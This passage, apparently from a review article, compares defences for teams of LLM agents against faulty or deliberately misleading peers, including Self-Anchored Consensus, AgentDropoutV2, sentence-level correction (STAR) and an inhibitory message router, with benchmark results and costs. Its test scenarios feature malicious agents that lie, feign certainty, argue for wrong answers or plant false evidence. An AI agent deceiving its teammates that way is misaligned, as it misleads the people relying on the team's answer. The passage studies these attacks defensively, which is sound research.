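After 40 questions, the researchers used 40 new questions and 12 paired runs to compare agents that kept the program's memory with agents that started afresh. With memory, the share of choices that went to another agent with a useful passage rose by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3 32B and 4.1 for Gemma 4 31B. The final score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, changed by −1.3 points for Qwen (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 0.6) and +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to 1.0).

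These intervals are consistent with a small benefit from memory, and there are two reasons to expect no more than that. First, the agents without a memory also learned as they went. Second, consulting a better peer helps only if the agent uses the peer's answer. With Qwen, the peer had a better answer in 20.9% of consultations with memory and 18.7% without, but when the two answers differed, the agent adopted the peer's only about a quarter of the time. If agents adopted better answers at the same rate, memory would lead to about one more correction per 170 consultations.

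Memory can also go out of date. In a further study with Qwen3.5 9B, Chu and colleagues moved the useful passages to other agents after the first 40 questions. Agents with a memory then scored 1.5 points lower than agents without one, and 0.1 points lower when the passages stayed where they were. The study's main measure was the difference between these two gaps, and its confidence interval included zero.

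### Scoring neighbours' answers locally

Without a useful record, an agent can still examine the message. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a method called Self-Anchored Consensus for teams in which some agents may make mistakes or lie. It needs no central referee:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
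2. It reads the answers of its neighbours, the agents it has links to, and scores them in the same way. Any confidence that the neighbours claim has no effect.
3. It looks at the neighbours that scored below its own answer and drops the lowest of them, up to a fixed number *F*.
4. It revises its answer with the remaining answers and their scores in view, and scores the result.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds. *F* is the maximum number of unreliable neighbours that any agent should have to withstand. Suppose *F* is 1, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It drops the answer scored 0.4 and keeps the other two, even though 0.6 is also below 0.7.

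Dropping messages can split a team. If two groups of four agents are connected by a single link and the agents at its ends drop each other's messages, the groups can settle on different answers without hearing from each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require a network in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. That agent drops at most *F* neighbours, so it still hears from someone outside.

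The condition also sets a minimum team size. When *F* is 3, even a fully connected team of six does not meet it, because if the team is split into two groups of three, each agent has only three neighbours outside its group. A fully connected team of seven does meet it, and the main experiments used seven agents.

The network condition keeps messages passing between agents but cannot make the scores accurate. The method assumes that each agent tends to score correct answers above wrong ones. As the paper acknowledges, an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may give its correct neighbours low scores and drop them. Each agent rereads and scores the messages with its own model, so the scoring adds no outside information and is subject to the self-knowledge limit.

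Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones, and one that sent a weak model's answers while claiming to be certain. On 500 mathematics problems, the strong agents, running on Qwen3 4B, improved from 68% to 71% or 72%, depending on the network. The weak agents improved from 42–44% to 55–60%. On the 30 harder problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the strong agents fell from 74–78% to 67–70%.

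How well a filter appears to work depends on the baseline. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents solved every problem in another competition on their own. After six rounds with three misleading peers, they got 93% right with Self-Anchored Consensus, compared with 10% under an older method that trusts the confidence senders claim. The filter prevented most of the damage from communication, but the agents would have kept their 100% by reading no messages at all.

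### Checking messages against past failures

A checker may do better if it knows which mistakes to look for. In *AgentDropoutV2*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first ran a team of agents on mathematics problems with known answers. A stronger model then read the failures and listed error patterns, each with a name, a description and the conditions in which it tends to occur.

When the team works on a new problem, the system intercepts each message before other agents read it. A checking model finds the five most relevant patterns and decides whether the message fits any of them. If so, the sender receives an explanation and rewrites the message, up to three times. If the last version still fits a pattern, the system discards it. If too few messages remain, the team starts again.

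The patterns bring in outside information about past problems, because known answers showed which runs had failed. They contain no evidence about the new problem, so the checker must still judge whether a pattern applies. The patterns also resemble lessons stored without an acceptance test, because a model removes near-duplicates but nothing measures whether each pattern improves results before it is added.

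With Qwen3 8B, average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks was:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 47.3% |
| Team without a filter | 49.0% |
| Five random patterns | 50.2% |
| Relevant patterns, no rewriting | 50.6% |
| One general instruction to check the logic | 52.2% |
| Relevant patterns, up to three rewrites | 55.3% |

Random error patterns did worse than the general instruction, so a list of possible errors helped only when it suited the problem. Rewriting faulty messages also mattered, since discarding them immediately gave only a small gain over not filtering.

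The overall gain of 6.3 points is less reliable than it looks because the average weights every benchmark equally. More than half of the gain comes from two competitions with 30 problems each, where the filtered team solved nine more problems across both. With the smaller Qwen3 4B, the same patterns produced a gain of 1.2 points.

The filter also rejected over 60% of the messages on those two competitions. Many of these were probably wrong, since the team solved only 40% and 30% of the problems, but the number of correct messages rejected can't be determined from the rejection rate. The first check is strict because a message fails if it matches any one of five patterns. If each pattern wrongly matched a correct message 10% of the time, and these errors were independent, 41% of correct messages would fail the first check.

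### Correcting single sentences

Rejecting a whole message also discards any true sentences in it. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called STAR that corrects the false sentences and leaves the rest. A verifying model labels each sentence true or false, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each sentence it labels false. If the confidence values for the sentences labelled false add up to more than a threshold, STAR puts the corrections into the message and excludes the sender from the final vote.

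In one example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium, and the correct option is "concert". A misleading agent wrote three sentences in favour of "building". The verifier accepted the first two, which described how the stadium uses power, and rejected the third, which was the conclusion, with a confidence of 0.4. It added the correction that the band needed power for its instruments, amplifiers and lights.

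Teams of five agents, two of them malicious, answered 400 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets. Their average accuracy across three models and two patterns of attack was 33.0% without a defence and 69.8% with STAR. Accuracy was 45.0% when suspicious agents were excluded from the vote but their messages weren't corrected, and 63.8% when messages were corrected but no one was excluded, so most of the gain came from the corrections.

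The verifier has no documents or tests to consult, and its corrections can effectively answer the question. In the stadium example, the correction practically names the right option to every agent that reads the message. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the verifier solving the question for the team. Scoring the verifier's own answers would show how much the discussion added.

STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents, but that rate does not measure how many honest agents lost their votes by mistake. Honest agents that write long messages may be especially at risk, because the verifier can misjudge each sentence and suspicion is summed rather than averaged.

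### Forwarding evidence and leaving out opinions

Checking each sentence cannot repair a message that misleads by omission, and discarding the message also fails if it contains a fact the reader needs. In the stock example, suppose the inventory sheets are a day old and add up to 410 crates. The delivery records have two entries, one for 240 crates at the northern warehouse and one for 60 crates that arrived at the southern warehouse this morning. The summary reports a stock of 240 crates plus 60 new ones. An agent answers 300 if it trusts the summary and 410 if it discards it. To reach the correct answer of 470, the agent must add the 60 new crates to the 410 on the sheets and ignore the summary's total.

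A method called inhibitory message passing avoids this choice by forwarding the original entries. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, took the idea from models of the brain in which inhibition cancels repeated signals so that rare ones can get through. A program called a router sits between the agents and follows three rules:

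1. When a message restates a sentence from the sender's own evidence, the router forwards the original sentence and nothing else from the message.
2. It delivers each sentence to an agent at most once per round, no matter how many peers repeat it.
3. It skips agents that already have the sentence in their own evidence.

With *C*ⱼ for the evidence sentences that peer *j* has restated so far, and *E*ᵢ for the evidence agent *i* already holds, the agent receives:

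(*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ …) \ *E*ᵢ

The router sends each agent everything its peers have restated, except what the agent already has. It detects restated sentences by their rare words, so it needs no model calls. In the stock example, it would send both entries from the delivery records, and the second agent could see that the figure of 240 covered only the north.

Unlike a filter that rereads messages, the router gives agents evidence they did not have. The researchers tested it on tasks where all the agents share some evidence that points to a wrong answer or to none, and a few of them hold the decisive facts. In the paper's example, a patient's chart suggests a heart attack, but three test results held by different agents together point to a tear in the aorta. When the agents exchange ordinary messages, they keep repeating the chart's contents and the wrong diagnosis.

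Across three benchmarks and two small models, the router raised average accuracy by 39 to 77 points. Stronger models also benefited. On one benchmark, GPT-6 Luna scored between 18% and 39% with ordinary messages, depending on group size, and between 91% and 94% with the router. When 32 agents searched for their own passages instead of being assigned them by the researchers, the gain was 19 to 32 points.

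### Why the original wording mattered

The researchers then changed what the router delivered. A neutral paraphrase of the evidence lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, but the sender's own version of the same fact lowered it by 35 to 51. Between 59% and 73% of the senders' sentences came from agents that favoured a wrong answer at the time, and their wording could pass on the error. According to one source sentence, a chemical leak had made a community centre safe only for short visits, but the sender described the centre as safe for a full day.

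Adding the senders' complete messages next to the evidence lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 88% to 44% in groups of 16. Adding only their answers lowered it to 84%, so most of the drop on that benchmark came from the senders' reasoning. On questions that combine facts from several passages, adding only the answers did more harm, lowering accuracy from 57% to 42%.

The number of peers behind an answer could also outweigh the evidence. In another test, single agents received all the decisive facts along with nine messages containing reasoning and answers. They were correct in 95% to 100% of cases when eight of the messages backed the right answer, but in only 11% to 35% when eight backed the wrong one.

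### What the router misses

The router loses any useful result that appears in a message but not in a source sentence, such as a growth rate an agent calculated, part of a program or a draft plan. Siboni and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on such results. The router also cannot forward a fact until the agent holding it restates it. On one benchmark, about a fifth of the needed deliveries failed in each round for this reason.

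The router can also pass on false evidence because it does not check whether a sentence is true. Planting one false sentence lowered accuracy from 88% to 82% with Qwen3 8B and from 88% to 79% with Olmo 3 7B. Accuracy fell more, by 34 and 48 points, when every agent had all the evidence from the start. The router probably limited the damage because it forwarded the false sentence only if a message restated it.

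Even accurate evidence does not help if agents cannot combine it. When the number of necessary facts grew with the group, Qwen3 8B's accuracy with the router fell from 99% with 8 agents to 17% with 64. In the largest groups, only 13% of deliveries contained every missing fact, and agents that received such a delivery answered correctly only 20% of the time.

### The cost of running each filter

The methods differ widely in the computation they add:

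| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Context Learning | One extra call to write the profile, and five earlier rounds to read |
| Credibility scoring | Two judge calls per round |
| Saved peer memory | No model calls to choose a peer |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 91 calls for seven agents over six rounds, against 49 without scoring |
| AgentDropoutV2 | Up to four checks and three rewrites per message, and sometimes a restart |
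| Sentence-level correction | About twice the tokens of an undefended team |
| Inhibitory message passing | 10% to 46% fewer tokens than ordinary messages |

A filter that uses more computation should have to outperform other uses of the same amount of computation. The 91 calls in Self-Anchored Consensus could instead produce 13 independent answers from each of the seven agents. More answers would not help much against a hostile majority, but they can reduce unintentional errors, and a majority vote over independent answers has outperformed debate before. This comparison matters most for AgentDropoutV2, whose agents were not instructed to mislead anyone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues compared AgentDropoutV2 with a single agent and an unfiltered team, but not with a vote over repeated answers that used the same amount of computation.
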